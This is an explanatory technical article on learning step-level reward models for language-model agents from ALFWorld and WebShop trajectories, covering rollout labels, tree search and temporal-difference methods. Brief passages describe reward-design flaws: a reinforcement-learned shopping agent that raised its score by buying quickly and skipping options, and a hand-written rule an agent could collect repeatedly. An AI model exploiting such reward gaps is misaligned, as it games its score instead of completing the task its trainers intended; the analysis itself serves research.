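# Learning reward models for language-model agents from trajectories

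## What a trajectory records and which rewards are missing

In a language-model agent, a language model carries out a task by acting in an environment, such as a web browser, a code repository or a simulated house, and reading the result of each action. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error. The agent attempts tasks and receives numerical scores, called rewards, and training updates the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Usually the only reward is an *outcome reward*, a single score for the finished attempt, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A *process reward* scores each step.

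Few environments supply process rewards, so researchers learn them by training a second model, the reward model, on recorded attempts. The record of one attempt, called a *trajectory*, contains the instruction followed by the observations and actions in order. A step, or turn, is one action and the environment's response. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts the final grade of a whole attempt, and a process reward model (PRM) scores every step. Much of the work on small trained agents uses trajectories from two text environments, ALFWorld and WebShop.

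### A household task in ALFWorld

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned simulated rooms into text games. Every task starts with finding an object, and in three of the six task types the agent must then heat, cool or clean it and put it somewhere. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) gives a typical instruction, "heat mug and put it in cabinet". The opening observation lists the furniture and appliances but not where the mug is. The agent types commands such as "go to", "take", "open", "heat" and "put", and learns what a cupboard holds only by going there and opening it. A command that fails or changes nothing returns "Nothing happens".

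*A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025), a paper on training planners for agents, includes a transcript in which such a task takes eight commands. The agent goes to a countertop, sees a mug among the eggs and tomatoes, and takes it. It goes to the microwave, opens it and heats the mug, then goes to a cabinet, opens it and puts the mug inside.

Behind the text, the simulator keeps a list of logical facts: the player is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, the microwave is closed. Each valid command rewrites some of them. Success is a test on these facts, namely whether an object of the right kind, in the right condition, is in the right place. In a run that *ECOS* (2026) describes, the environment returned a reward of 10.0 and a "done" signal when a heated mug reached the coffee machine. (The size of the number is a convention; most papers use 1.)

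The agent in the eight-command transcript nevertheless failed. It was told to "put a hot cup in the cabinet" but stored a mug, and ALFWorld treats mugs and cups as different objects. The same eight commands would have completed Choudhury's mug task. After storing the mug, the agent wrote "Task complete", received "Nothing happens", and continued this way until it reached the 30-step limit. In another run at the same task, with a plan in its prompt, the agent made the same mistake, but then found two cups in the sink, heated one, stored it and succeeded after 16 steps. About half of that successful trajectory was wasted on a mug.

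### A purchase in WebShop

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a mock online shop with 1.18 million products from amazon.com. It comes with some 12,000 shopping instructions from crowd workers. The agent moves among four types of page: search, results, item and item detail. On the search page it can only type a query, and everywhere else it can only click.

*ReAct* (2022), which introduced a way of prompting models to alternate written reasoning with actions, includes the full record of an agent making a purchase. The agent's instruction is to buy a 3-ounce bottle of bright citrus deodorant for sensitive skin, for under 50 dollars. It completes the episode in five actions. It searches for those words and gets 50 results, the top one a matching deodorant at $10.99. It then clicks on the product, the scent "bright citrus", the size "3 ounce (pack of 1)", and "Buy Now".

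The click on the buy button also triggers the grading. WebShop compares the purchase with requirements that lie behind the instruction:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{att}} + m_{\text{opt}} + m_{\text{price}}}{n_{\text{att}} + n_{\text{opt}} + 1}$$

$n_{\text{att}}$ and $n_{\text{opt}}$ are the numbers of attributes and options that the instruction requires, $m_{\text{att}}$ and $m_{\text{opt}}$ count how many of these the purchase has, and $m_{\text{price}}$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if not. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ compares product texts and lowers the score when the agent has bought the wrong kind of product, such as butter instead of a plant-based meat that shares its labels.

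One instruction in the WebShop paper is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather and have puffy soles, for under 90 dollars. The reward's denominator is 4 because it includes two hidden attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and the price condition. An agent that buys the right shoe within the price limit but does not select the colour scores 0.75. Only $r = 1$ counts as success, although a product other than the one the crowd worker had in mind can reach it.

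### States, returns and values

Reinforcement learning has a standard vocabulary for such records. The *state* at step $t$ is everything the agent has to go on, which for a language model means the interaction history:

$$s_t = (u, o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

with $u$ the instruction, $o$ the observations and $a$ the actions. The *policy* $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the model that chooses actions, written as a probability distribution over actions given that history. In an ALFWorld prompt from *SAPO* (2026), the history takes the form of a short text that restates the task, lists the earlier actions and gives the current observation.

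A history records only part of the world's state. The cups were in the sink before the agent looked there, but the history did not yet include them. This explains an apparent disagreement: Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, write the environment's responses as deterministic, while Choudhury calls them unknown and stochastic. Both descriptions fit ALFWorld, because the simulator follows fixed rules, but the same history is compatible with many kitchens and the agent cannot determine which one it is in.

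The *return* from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards still to come, each shrunk by a *discount* factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

At $\gamma = 0.95$, a success ten steps away is worth about 0.60 now. At $\gamma = 1$, with a reward only at the end, every step of a trajectory has the same return, which is the main reason outcome rewards are hard to learn from.

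Three averages of the return do most of the work from here on. The *action value* is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ now and then follows its policy. The *state value* averages this over the actions the policy might take. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$
$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q^\pi(s,a)]$$
$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

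With a 0-or-1 outcome reward and no discount, $Q$ is the probability of eventual success. Suppose an agent at the sink goes on to finish the cup task in 60% of its runs, but in 80% of those where it immediately picks up a cup. Then $V = 0.6$, $Q = 0.8$ for picking up the cup, and the advantage is 0.2. The reward for that step, $r(s,a)$, is still 0 because the task is not yet complete.

A "process reward" can therefore mean any of three numbers, depending on the paper. Choudhury's AgentPRM and Xi's AgentPRM, two different methods from 2025, both predict action values, but the training of Xi's version adds a term for how much the value changes from one step to the next. Neither labels steps as correct or incorrect, whereas PRMs for mathematical reasoning usually do. Xi and colleagues argue that correctness is the wrong notion for agents, since a bad click on a web page does little harm if the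 next click is the back button.

### Turns and tokens

An agent's action is itself a long string. In the *SAPO* prompt the model first writes out its reasoning and then gives one admissible command, and it produces all of this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t) = \prod_{j} \pi(a_{t,j} \mid s_t, a_{t,1}, \ldots, a_{t,j-1})$$

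An agent must choose which turn to take next and, within that turn, which token to write next. Choudhury points out that the usual software for training language models on feedback handles only the token choice, because it was made for single replies. With a reward model that scores turns, the software can treat each turn as one reply with one grade, and that grade already takes the later turns into account.

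*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods, reports that agent trajectories run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and that in one software-engineering setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. For a trajectory of that length, a process reward model (PRM) that scores turns reduces the number of decisions to score from about 131,000 to about 64. It doesn't identify which words in a turn deserved the score, and a good command gets the same score whether the reasoning before it was good or muddled.

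### Training and search methods

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce demonstrated actions by raising the probability it assigns to each one. It needs no reward. Its known weakness is that a model trained only on states an expert reached has little guidance on how to act after a mistake the expert never made.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. It makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the model. In the online version that Choudhury uses, the current policy generates both responses and the PRM determines which is better.

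*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers that of actions with negative advantage, using a learned value function to estimate the advantages. To keep each update small, it removes the gradient that would push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one further outside a narrow band around 1.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) drops the learned value function. It runs the same task $G$ times and compares each trajectory's final reward with the group:

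$$A_i = \frac{R(\tau_i) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, every token of the successful ones gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every token of the others about −0.58. If all eight fail, all the advantages are zero and the group teaches nothing.

Most of these methods come with a *KL penalty*, a charge for drifting away from a reference policy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Choudhury's version maximises

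$$\mathbb{E}[Q_\phi(s,a)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(a \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{i-1}(a \mid s)\big)$$

where $Q_\phi$ is the learned reward model, $\pi_{i-1}$ the policy from the previous round and $\beta$ the strength of the charge. The reason is practical. The reward model learned from trajectories of the previous policy, and its scores become unreliable on behaviour that policy never showed.

A reward model can also help without further training of the policy. *Best-of-N* samples N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Xi and colleagues sample whole trajectories, while Choudhury samples single turns. The difference matters outside a simulator, where an agent can draft sixteen possible next actions and take only one, but can't complete sixteen purchases and keep only the best.

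*Beam search* keeps several partial trajectories, tries a few next actions from each, and retains those that the PRM scores highest. Xi and colleagues use it, but Choudhury considers it impractical for agents because nobody can list in advance the states an action might lead to. Both positions are reasonable, since beam search works where the experimenter can copy or restore the environment at any step, which is easy in a text game but rarely possible on a live website.

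### Why one score after thirty steps teaches slowly

GRPO doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a run, because it gives every step the same credit. In the 16-step run that stored a hot cup, each move with the mug gets as much credit as finding the cup. When a run fails only at the last command, GRPO penalizes the correct moves as much as the final mistake.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured how often this happens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with GRPO. Fewer than 27% of its trajectories completed the task. Between 39% and 47% reached at least one subgoal, such as heating the object, but then failed and received zero reward, the same as trajectories that achieved nothing. Among actions that the agent took in identical states in different trajectories, more than 40% at the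 peak received a positive advantage in one trajectory and a negative one in another.

Wang and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that over 73% of the samples carry no learning signal. Under GRPO's formula, a failed trajectory gets a negative advantage whenever another attempt in its group succeeds, and the contradictory credit they report could not arise without these negative advantages. However, the reward does not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Contradictory credit is not in itself a mistake. An action that leads to success half the time should sometimes get positive credit and sometimes negative, and the average comes out right over enough trajectories. The difficulty is collecting enough of them, since each one takes dozens of model calls and environment responses.

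The GRPO agent did worse on longer tasks, solving 76.7% of those that need at most four steps and 53.5% of those that need more than seven. Longer tasks are harder anyway, so this gap alone is weak evidence about credit assignment. But the same model solved 92.9% of the long tasks when it was trained with extra rewards for reaching subgoals and with advantages computed separately for each stretch between them, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from the feedback.

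### Why not write the step rewards by hand

Those subgoal rewards came from hand-written rules. In ALFWorld the rules detect events such as an object being successfully picked up or heated, and in WebShop they detect page changes that lead towards the target product. As Wang and colleagues stress, this takes no learned model and no human labelling of steps, but someone still has to know each environment's subgoals and write code that recognises them. That can be done quickly for two simple simulators, but it may not be feasible for an agent that handles email or repairs software.

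The rules are also easy to get wrong. Choudhury objects that a hand-designed reward has to capture every condition of success and failure. A rule that rewards any completed heating would have rewarded the agent that heated a mug when the task called for a cup. *ECOS* records the opposite error, a failed run in which the agent heated a cup when the task called for a mug. Checking the object against the instruction would catch both errors, but an agent could still collect the reward repeatedly by heating the same cup, so the rule must also track what it has already rewarded.

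Rules that reward closeness to the goal have a different flaw. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to leave a web page to log in before it can post a comment there. Such a rule would count logging in as a step backwards because it takes the agent further from the comment box.

A careful score for the finished task can still change behaviour in ways its designers did not want. When Yao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to an agent that had first imitated human shoppers, its average WebShop score rose from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100. But its average episode shrank from 9.4 to 4.8 pages, and its score for choosing the right options fell from 45.2 to 38.9. The share of perfect purchases barely changed, from 29.1% to 28.7%. Yao and colleagues attributed this to too little exploration. The scoring formula allows it because an agent that buys quickly and skips the options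 still gets most of the points.

### Three situations that papers blur

ALFWorld's test on logical facts and WebShop's formula are both hand-written rewards. WebShop's formula also relies on a pool of 670 product attributes that its makers extracted automatically and then filtered manually. So when a paper in this field claims to learn without hand-written or manually labelled rewards, it usually means that nobody wrote rewards for the *steps*. What else is missing depends on the data, and there are three cases.

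**A success check exists, and only the step rewards are learned.** Both AgentPRMs work in this setting. The agent attempts many tasks, the environment grades each attempt, and the method estimates step rewards from those grades, for instance by averaging the results of repeated attempts that pass through the same step. This requires an environment that can run thousands of times and an accurate check. If the check wrongly accepts mugs as cups, the PRM will learn to reward the same error.

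**Only expert demonstrations exist.** The expert may be a person, a program or a stronger model. The data contain good behaviour but no grades, so no action is labelled as bad. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods, which infer a reward from behaviour, therefore contrast the expert's behaviour with the agent's own attempts. The agent still needs an environment to act in, but these methods do not use the environment's score.

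Experiments on this case still tend to use the success check for some steps. InversePRM, Choudhury's method for learning from demonstrations, trains without outcome rewards, but its last step returns the policy that did best on a validation set. In ALFWorld, the natural way to measure that is with the built-in success check. The demonstrations also have to be good, and some person or process has to have verified that they are. A team with no success check would have to choose its final model some other way.

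**Only rankings or judgements of whole trajectories exist.** This is the position of someone who can look at two finished runs and say which is better, but cannot write the test down. It is also where the training of chat models on human feedback began. As Zhang recounts, that work fitted a reward model to human preferences and then trained the language model against it with PPO, on single replies of around 500 tokens. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring one trajectory to another depends on the difference between their scores:

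$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))}}$$

Fitting $R$ to many such comparisons yields an ORM, so a second method still has to derive the step rewards. The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every $R$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and if eight attempts at storing a hot cup all fail, one of them will still score highest. A judge who marks each run as a pass or a fail avoids this problem and produces the same kind of data as a success check, except that the judge can be wrong. Zhang therefore treats such judgements as proxies until someone has compared them with what happens when the agent acts.

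A paper can use comparisons without belonging to this third group. Choudhury also trains a PRM on ranked pairs of actions with the Bradley–Terry formula, but ranks the actions by their values, which come from ALFWorld's success check, so no one had to judge the pairs.

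## Scoring steps by repeated rollouts

When an environment can grade finished attempts, the simplest way to score a step is to run the agent many times and measure how often it succeeds after taking that step. These scores are called Monte Carlo labels because they are averages over random samples. A reward model trained on them can score steps outside the recorded runs. Choudhury's AgentPRM applies this method to language-model agents.

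### From finished runs to labels

AgentPRM repeats three stages. First, the current policy attempts the training tasks, and the outcomes determine a label for each step. A process reward model (PRM) then learns to predict the labels. Finally, reinforcement learning updates the policy to prefer actions that the PRM scores highly. The last two stages use standard software for training on human feedback, so only the labelling is new.

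One run of the policy in the environment is a *rollout*. Choudhury rolls the policy out several times on the same task so that different runs pass through the same states. A lookup table stores, for every state $s$ and action $a$, the set $\mathcal{G}(s,a)$ of trajectories in which the agent took $a$ in $s$. The label is the average of their returns from that step on:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(s,a)|} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{G}(s,a)} \; \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

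where $t$ is the step at which trajectory $\tau$ reaches $s$. Choudhury then scales the labels to between 0 and 1, which matters in an environment that pays, say, 10 for a success.

Suppose an agent has to put a hot cup in a cabinet and has just found a mug on the countertop. In four rollouts it leaves the mug and goes to the sink, and three of these succeed. In five others it takes the mug, and only one succeeds, when the agent notices the mistake in time. With no discount, going to the sink gets the label 3/4 = 0.75 and taking the mug gets 1/5 = 0.2. A discount also penalises delay. If the three successes after going to the sink each take six more steps and the one after taking the mug takes fourteen, then at $\gamma = 0.95$ the labels drop to about 0.55 and 0.10.

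The PRM, $Q_\phi$, learns the labels by minimising a soft cross-entropy loss, "soft" because the label can be a fraction:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{Q} \log Q_\phi(s,a) + (1-\hat{Q}) \log\big(1-Q_\phi(s,a)\big)\right]$$

For each step, the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the label. If the label is 0.75, the loss is 0.56 for a prediction of 0.75 and 0.79 for an overconfident prediction of 0.95. The trained model therefore predicts the current policy's action values.

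Labels from so few runs are noisy. Even if going to the sink and taking the mug were equally good, the sink would get at least three of the four successes by chance one time in six. The PRM evens out some of this noise because it learns from many similar steps in other kitchens. It would also do part of the averaging without the lookup table, since four separate examples labelled 1, 1, 1 and 0 pull its prediction towards the same 0.75. The PRM can therefore still be trained when most steps occur only once, but each label is then much less reliable.

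### The "any success" rule from mathematics

The idea of labelling steps by sampling what follows them was already in use for mathematical reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, wanted to avoid paying people to check every line of a solution. They had a language model complete each partial solution $N = 8$ times and counted the completions $c$ that reached the correct answer. They defined two possible labels:

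$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{c}{N} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

They trained on the hard labels for convenience, because a language model can learn to output one of two marker words without any change to its design. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that both rules are still common.

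In the hot-cup example, the hard rule labels both actions 1, so the difference between 0.75 and 0.2 is lost. More sampling makes this worse. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time after some action, the hard label has a 34% chance of being 1 after eight samples and a 96% chance after 64. Wang, Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they checked 160 steps by hand. With four completions, their hard labels were right 86% of the time. With more completions, the hard labels became less accurate, while the soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. Reward models trained on either kind of label still performed about equally well.

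The hard rule works better for mathematics than for agents. A wrong line of algebra usually makes everything after it wrong, so one correct completion is fair evidence that the line was correct. An agent in a kitchen that picks up a mug instead of a cup can put the mug down and go back for the cup, so one success is only weak evidence that the earlier step was good.

The mathematical procedure also takes a lot of computation on long tasks because it starts new completions from every step. For a 30-step agent run, eight continuations from each step to step 30 would add 3,480 steps, while eight complete runs take 240. Choudhury's lookup table gets its averages from complete runs, but a step has more than one sample only if several runs happen to include that same step.

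### Three rounds on ALFWorld

Choudhury tested the loop on ALFWorld with Llama-3.2-3B, a model with three billion parameters, as both policy and PRM. The first policy, $\pi_0$, came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and each of the three rounds used 10,000 rollouts. The test games came from outside the training distribution and had a limit of 30 actions. In the last column, the PRM picks the best of 16 drafts at every turn. (The numbers of games follow from the percentages.)

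| Policy | Success | Games solved, of 134 | Average actions | Success with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ (SFT) | 64.9% | 87 | 14.9 | 67.9% |
| $\pi_1$ | 73.9% | 99 | 14.0 | 84.3% |
| $\pi_2$ | 85.8% | 115 | 12.6 | 88.8% |
| $\pi_3$ | 88.1% | 118 | 12.7 | 91.0% |

The overall gain of 31 games is far too large to come from a lucky choice of test games. The later differences are less certain, since the third round added only three games and best-of-16 another four. The second round brought the largest gain, which Choudhury suggests is because its PRM learned from more successful trajectories than the first.

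For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, solved 76.1% of the games with the same prompt but without training on ALFWorld. The experiment shows that the loop works, but not how much of the gain comes from scoring steps, because Choudhury's comparison doesn't include an agent trained on the same rollouts with outcome rewards alone.

The paper is also unclear about how much data the results required. Choudhury describes the experiment as using 10,000 rollouts per round, but later attributes the same 73.9% to 70,000 rollouts. Spread evenly over the 3,257 training games, 10,000 rollouts would give each game about three attempts, and 70,000 would give each about 21. With only three attempts, a label like 0.75 or 0.2 is impossible, and most steps after the opening moves would have a single sample. In a separate experiment with 10,000 rollouts, Choudhury blamed noise in the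 PRM for a temporary fall in success from 64% to 32%.

### Absolute scores or rankings

The PRM learns an absolute score for each action, but the policy update and best-of-N only use it to rank responses to the same state. Choudhury therefore tried training it on rankings directly. This should work better because judging which of two commands is better is probably easier than estimating each one's chance of success. Advantages also tend to vary less than action values, because they leave out how hard the state itself is.

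For the relative version, Choudhury listed the actions tried in each state with their labels, and kept pairs whose labels differed by at least a margin $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.5$, going to the sink and taking the mug would form such a pair. The PRM then minimised the Bradley–Terry loss

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(Q_\phi(s,a_1) - Q_\phi(s,a_2)\big)\right]$$

where $a_1$ is the better action and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. With 70,000 rollouts, the absolute and relative losses led to similar success rates, which surprised Choudhury. The explanation Choudhury offers is that the relative loss had much less data. It has to discard every state that the agent visited only once, and there were far fewer states with several visits.

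If this is right, the relative loss may be the better objective and have tied only because it was trained on less data. An experiment with equal amounts of data would test that. Unlike rankings, absolute scores can also show that every available action is bad, for instance when the agent has two steps left and still hasn't found a cup.

### Labels from tree search

Independent rollouts use as much compute on unpromising partial trajectories as on promising ones. Tree search instead uses earlier results to choose where to sample next. Each node is a state and each branch is an action. By design, the search returns repeatedly to earlier nodes to try other actions.

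Zhai, Yang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2025), use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Every iteration starts from the task instruction and moves down the tree, choosing at each level the child with the highest value of

$$V(s) + \sqrt{\frac{\eta \ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

$V(s)$ is the average outcome of the runs through that node, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to it, $N(p)$ is the number of visits to its parent, and $\eta$ controls how much the search explores. If the parent has nine visits and $\eta = 1$, a child with an average of 0.5 after eight visits scores 1.02, and a child with an average of 0.3 after one visit scores 1.78, so the search tries the less-visited child. At a leaf of the tree, the agent samples several new actions and continues from them until the task ends or the run reaches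 a depth limit. The search then uses the result to update the averages of all the nodes above.

Each action's label is the average at the node it leads to, after at most 30 iterations by default. Zhai and colleagues consider these labels too rough to predict directly but good enough for ranking. At each step on the path to the best outcome, they pair the chosen action with the alternative that has the lowest label. They then train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on these preferences using direct preference optimisation (DPO). The model's score for an action depends on how much more probable the action is under the trained model than under a frozen copy from before DPO training.

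On 100 WebShop test instructions, this scoring model raised the average score of a 3.8-billion-parameter agent from 0.30 to 0.61. The agent drafted five actions at each step and took the one the model rated highest. When Zhai and colleagues trained the scoring model on preferences between whole trajectories instead, the agent reached only 0.50. This is more direct evidence for step labels than Choudhury's results, because the agent and the number of drafts were the same in both cases.

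The scoring model was less accurate where rewards were coarser. On new pairs, it picked the preferred action 83% of the time in WebShop but 67% of the time in HotPotQA, a question-answering task with a 0-or-1 reward. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the binary reward and to the search stopping as soon as one attempt succeeds. ALFWorld's reward is also binary, so results from WebShop, which gives partial scores, probably overstate how well the method works in general.

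Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, build a simpler tree. An agent trained by SFT completes a run, then starts further runs from its early steps, up to a depth of 3 in WebShop and 8 in ALFWorld. If a run ends with zero reward, the search doesn't expand that branch any further. The labels pass backwards from the ends of the branches:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')$$

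The maximum is over the actions the agent tried in the next state, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so an action two steps before a successful final action gets 0.81. Lin and colleagues rescale the labels in each tree to run from 0 to 1, then train a model to predict them by minimising the squared error.

Because of the maximum, these labels estimate how well an agent would do if it always chose the best continuation in the tree, whereas Choudhury's estimate how well the current policy does on average. With a 0-or-1 reward, this amounts to the "any success" rule with a discount for distance. In the hot-cup example, the two actions' labels would differ only because of the delay, at 0.53 for the sink and 0.23 for the mug before rescaling. Taking the maximum is reasonable for an agent that will use the model to pick every action, since it should avoid most of the bad continuations.

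Pruning creates the opposite error. An action that leads to success 60% of the time has a 40% chance of failing in its first run, and the search may then leave its label at zero.

With Llama-2-7B, the guided agent scored 82.8 on unseen ALFWorld tasks and 70.3 on WebShop, compared with 67.2 and 63.1 for SFT alone. Lin and colleagues also compared different labels on the same trees, using each to guide the agent as it generated data for its own further training. The maximum worked best, and averaged rewards did slightly better than copying the final reward to every step. However, this is weak evidence against averaging in general, because a pruned tree contains more samples from branches that have already succeeded, so its average no longer estimates the policy's success rate.

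Lin and colleagues describe random rollouts as computationally heavy, while Choudhury found them much simpler than Monte Carlo tree search. Tree search has to wait for the results of one iteration before it can choose the next, whereas independent rollouts can all run at the same time. Both can be right, because a search that needs fewer model calls may still take longer. The complete QLASS procedure, including all training, took one or two days for WebShop and four or five days for ALFWorld on four or eight A6000 GPUs.

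### Stopping when the reward rises

*RRO* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of actions to evaluate at each step. Its method, Reward Rising Optimization, first estimates the value of the agent's latest action by averaging the outcomes of $m$ rollouts from there. It then samples candidates for the next action one at a time, estimates the value of each in the same way, and stops at the first whose value is at least as high as the latest action's. The best and worst candidates form a preference pair, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs without a separate reward model.

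In principle, such a candidate always exists. With a reward only at the end and no discount, the value of a step is the average of the values of the actions that might follow it, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose them:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{a_{t+1}} \pi(a_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

At least one value in an average is at least as large as the average. If a step is worth 0.5 and the two possible next actions are worth 0.2 and 0.8, sampling stops when it reaches the action worth 0.8.

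In practice, all these values are estimates. If the $m$ rollouts from the previous step all happen to succeed, only a candidate whose rollouts all succeed can end the search. The rule also yields no pair to learn from when the first candidate meets it, because the best and worst candidates are then the same action.

With Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, the method reached an average WebShop score of 62.9 while sampling 1.86 candidates on average. Always sampling five gave 61.2. On InterCode-SQL, a benchmark of database queries, it scored 55.1 with 1.64 candidates, compared with 54.7 for five. The score differences are small, so the main benefit is sampling over 60% fewer candidates. Each candidate still needs its own $m$ rollouts.

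### What the labels depend on

All these methods need a success check, and flaws in the check lead to flawed labels. When the check gives partial scores, as WebShop's does, different outcomes can also produce the same average. A label of 0.75 may come from three perfect purchases and one that scored 0, or from four purchases of the right shoes in the wrong colour, each scoring 0.75.

Averaging also requires several samples from the same state, and how often states repeat depends on how a state is defined. If the state is the whole history, as in Choudhury's formulation, two runs share no states after their first differing command, even if the agent later reaches the same open microwave with the same cup in both. Matching only what the agent currently sees gives more repeats but may combine situations that differ in important ways. For example, a countertop can look the same whether or not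 the agent has already stored a hot cup.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) takes the looser approach to avoid new rollouts from every state, which it calls "prohibitively expensive". When a WebShop agent returns to an earlier results page, the method treats the page as the same state and compares the clicks made there. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that groups of matching states averaged about five members in both ALFWorld and WebShop.

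Such repeats are much rarer elsewhere. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, object that states seldom overlap in open-ended language environments, and they name Choudhury's method among those affected. *GAGPO* (2026), which also relies on matching, can recognise repeated states in ALFWorld and WebShop by exact text comparison because the observations there are deterministic. If observations varied more, most groups would shrink to one trajectory, and each label would be the outcome of that run. Temporal-difference labels reduce this dependence by using the model's estimate for the next step.

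Tree search and RRO don't have to wait for coincidences, but they do have to return to a chosen state. In ALFWorld, they can do this by replaying the same commands from the start of the same game. For an agent that works on software, they need a copy of its whole sandbox, the isolated computer system in which it acts. *DeltaBox* (2026) identifies the delay in making these copies as a limit on training speed. Some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, can't be undone at all (Oh, Li and colleagues, *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, 2026). Outside a sandbox, this is also a problem for Choudhury's method, because the first attempt changes the environment in which the second begins.

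Finally, the policy has to succeed some of the time. Before SFT, the Llama-2-7B model in Lin and colleagues' experiments scored zero on ALFWorld, so its own rollouts would have given every step the label 0. Choudhury, Lin and colleagues, and the RRO method all start with SFT on demonstrations, and QLASS also adds an expert's run to each tree. Even a policy with a 5% chance of success on every task would fail all three of its attempts on 86% of the tasks. A policy that always succeeds is just as uninformative, since it gives every step the label 1.

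## Scoring steps from single trajectories by temporal differences

Averaging the outcomes of several runs only works if the agent passes through the same state more than once. Temporal-difference methods avoid this requirement by using the reward model's predictions. Suppose the model estimates an agent's chance of success at 0.3 after one step and 0.5 after the next. The rise of 0.2 is evidence that the second step was good, even if no other run reached the same state.

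Xi's AgentPRM learns this way. Xi and colleagues sample 16 complete runs for each training task and never restart the agent partway through a run. The current reward model scores every step in a batch of runs. A formula combines these scores with each run's outcome to label each step, and the model trains on the labels. The updated model then scores the next batch, and the same formula produces its labels.

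### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues want the reward model to capture two things about a step. *Promise* is the agent's chance of eventual success after taking the step, which is the action value $Q$. *Progress* is how much the step changed that chance, which is the advantage. A single model $M_\phi$ learns both. It outputs only an action value, and its loss for promise is the squared distance from the label $\hat{Q}$:

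$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_\phi(s_t,a_t) - \hat{Q}(s_t,a_t)\big)^2\right]$$

The advantage is $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$, but the model doesn't predict $V$. Xi and colleagues get around this with two assumptions: the environment is deterministic, and it gives no reward before the end. If the previous action could only have led to the current state and earned nothing on the way, then (with no discount) the value of that action equals the value of the state, so $V(s_t) = Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$. Progress is then the difference between successive action values:

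$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The progress loss compares this difference in the model's scores with the same difference in the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\big(M_\phi(s_t,a_t) - M_\phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big) - \big(\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t) - \hat{Q}(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_Q + \beta \mathcal{L}_A$, with $\beta = 1$ in the experiments. (The paper's pseudocode halves $\mathcal{L}_A$, which has the same effect as a smaller $\beta$.)

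The progress loss penalizes errors in the change between successive scores. Suppose two successive steps have labels 0.3 and 0.5. If the model predicts 0.5 and 0.7, both scores are 0.2 too high, but the rise between them is correct. If it predicts 0.5 and 0.3, each score is still off by 0.2, but the model predicts a fall instead of a rise. The promise loss is 0.02 per step in both cases, while the progress loss is 0 in the first case and 0.16 in the second.

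Determinism is the less safe of the two assumptions. Suppose an agent looking for a cup opens a cabinet. It doesn't know what is inside, so the action value of opening the cabinet is 0.4. The cup is there, and the value of taking it is 0.9. The formula gives "take cup" a progress score of 0.5, but the value rose because the cup was in the cabinet. The true advantage of taking it is close to zero, since almost any policy would do so at that point.

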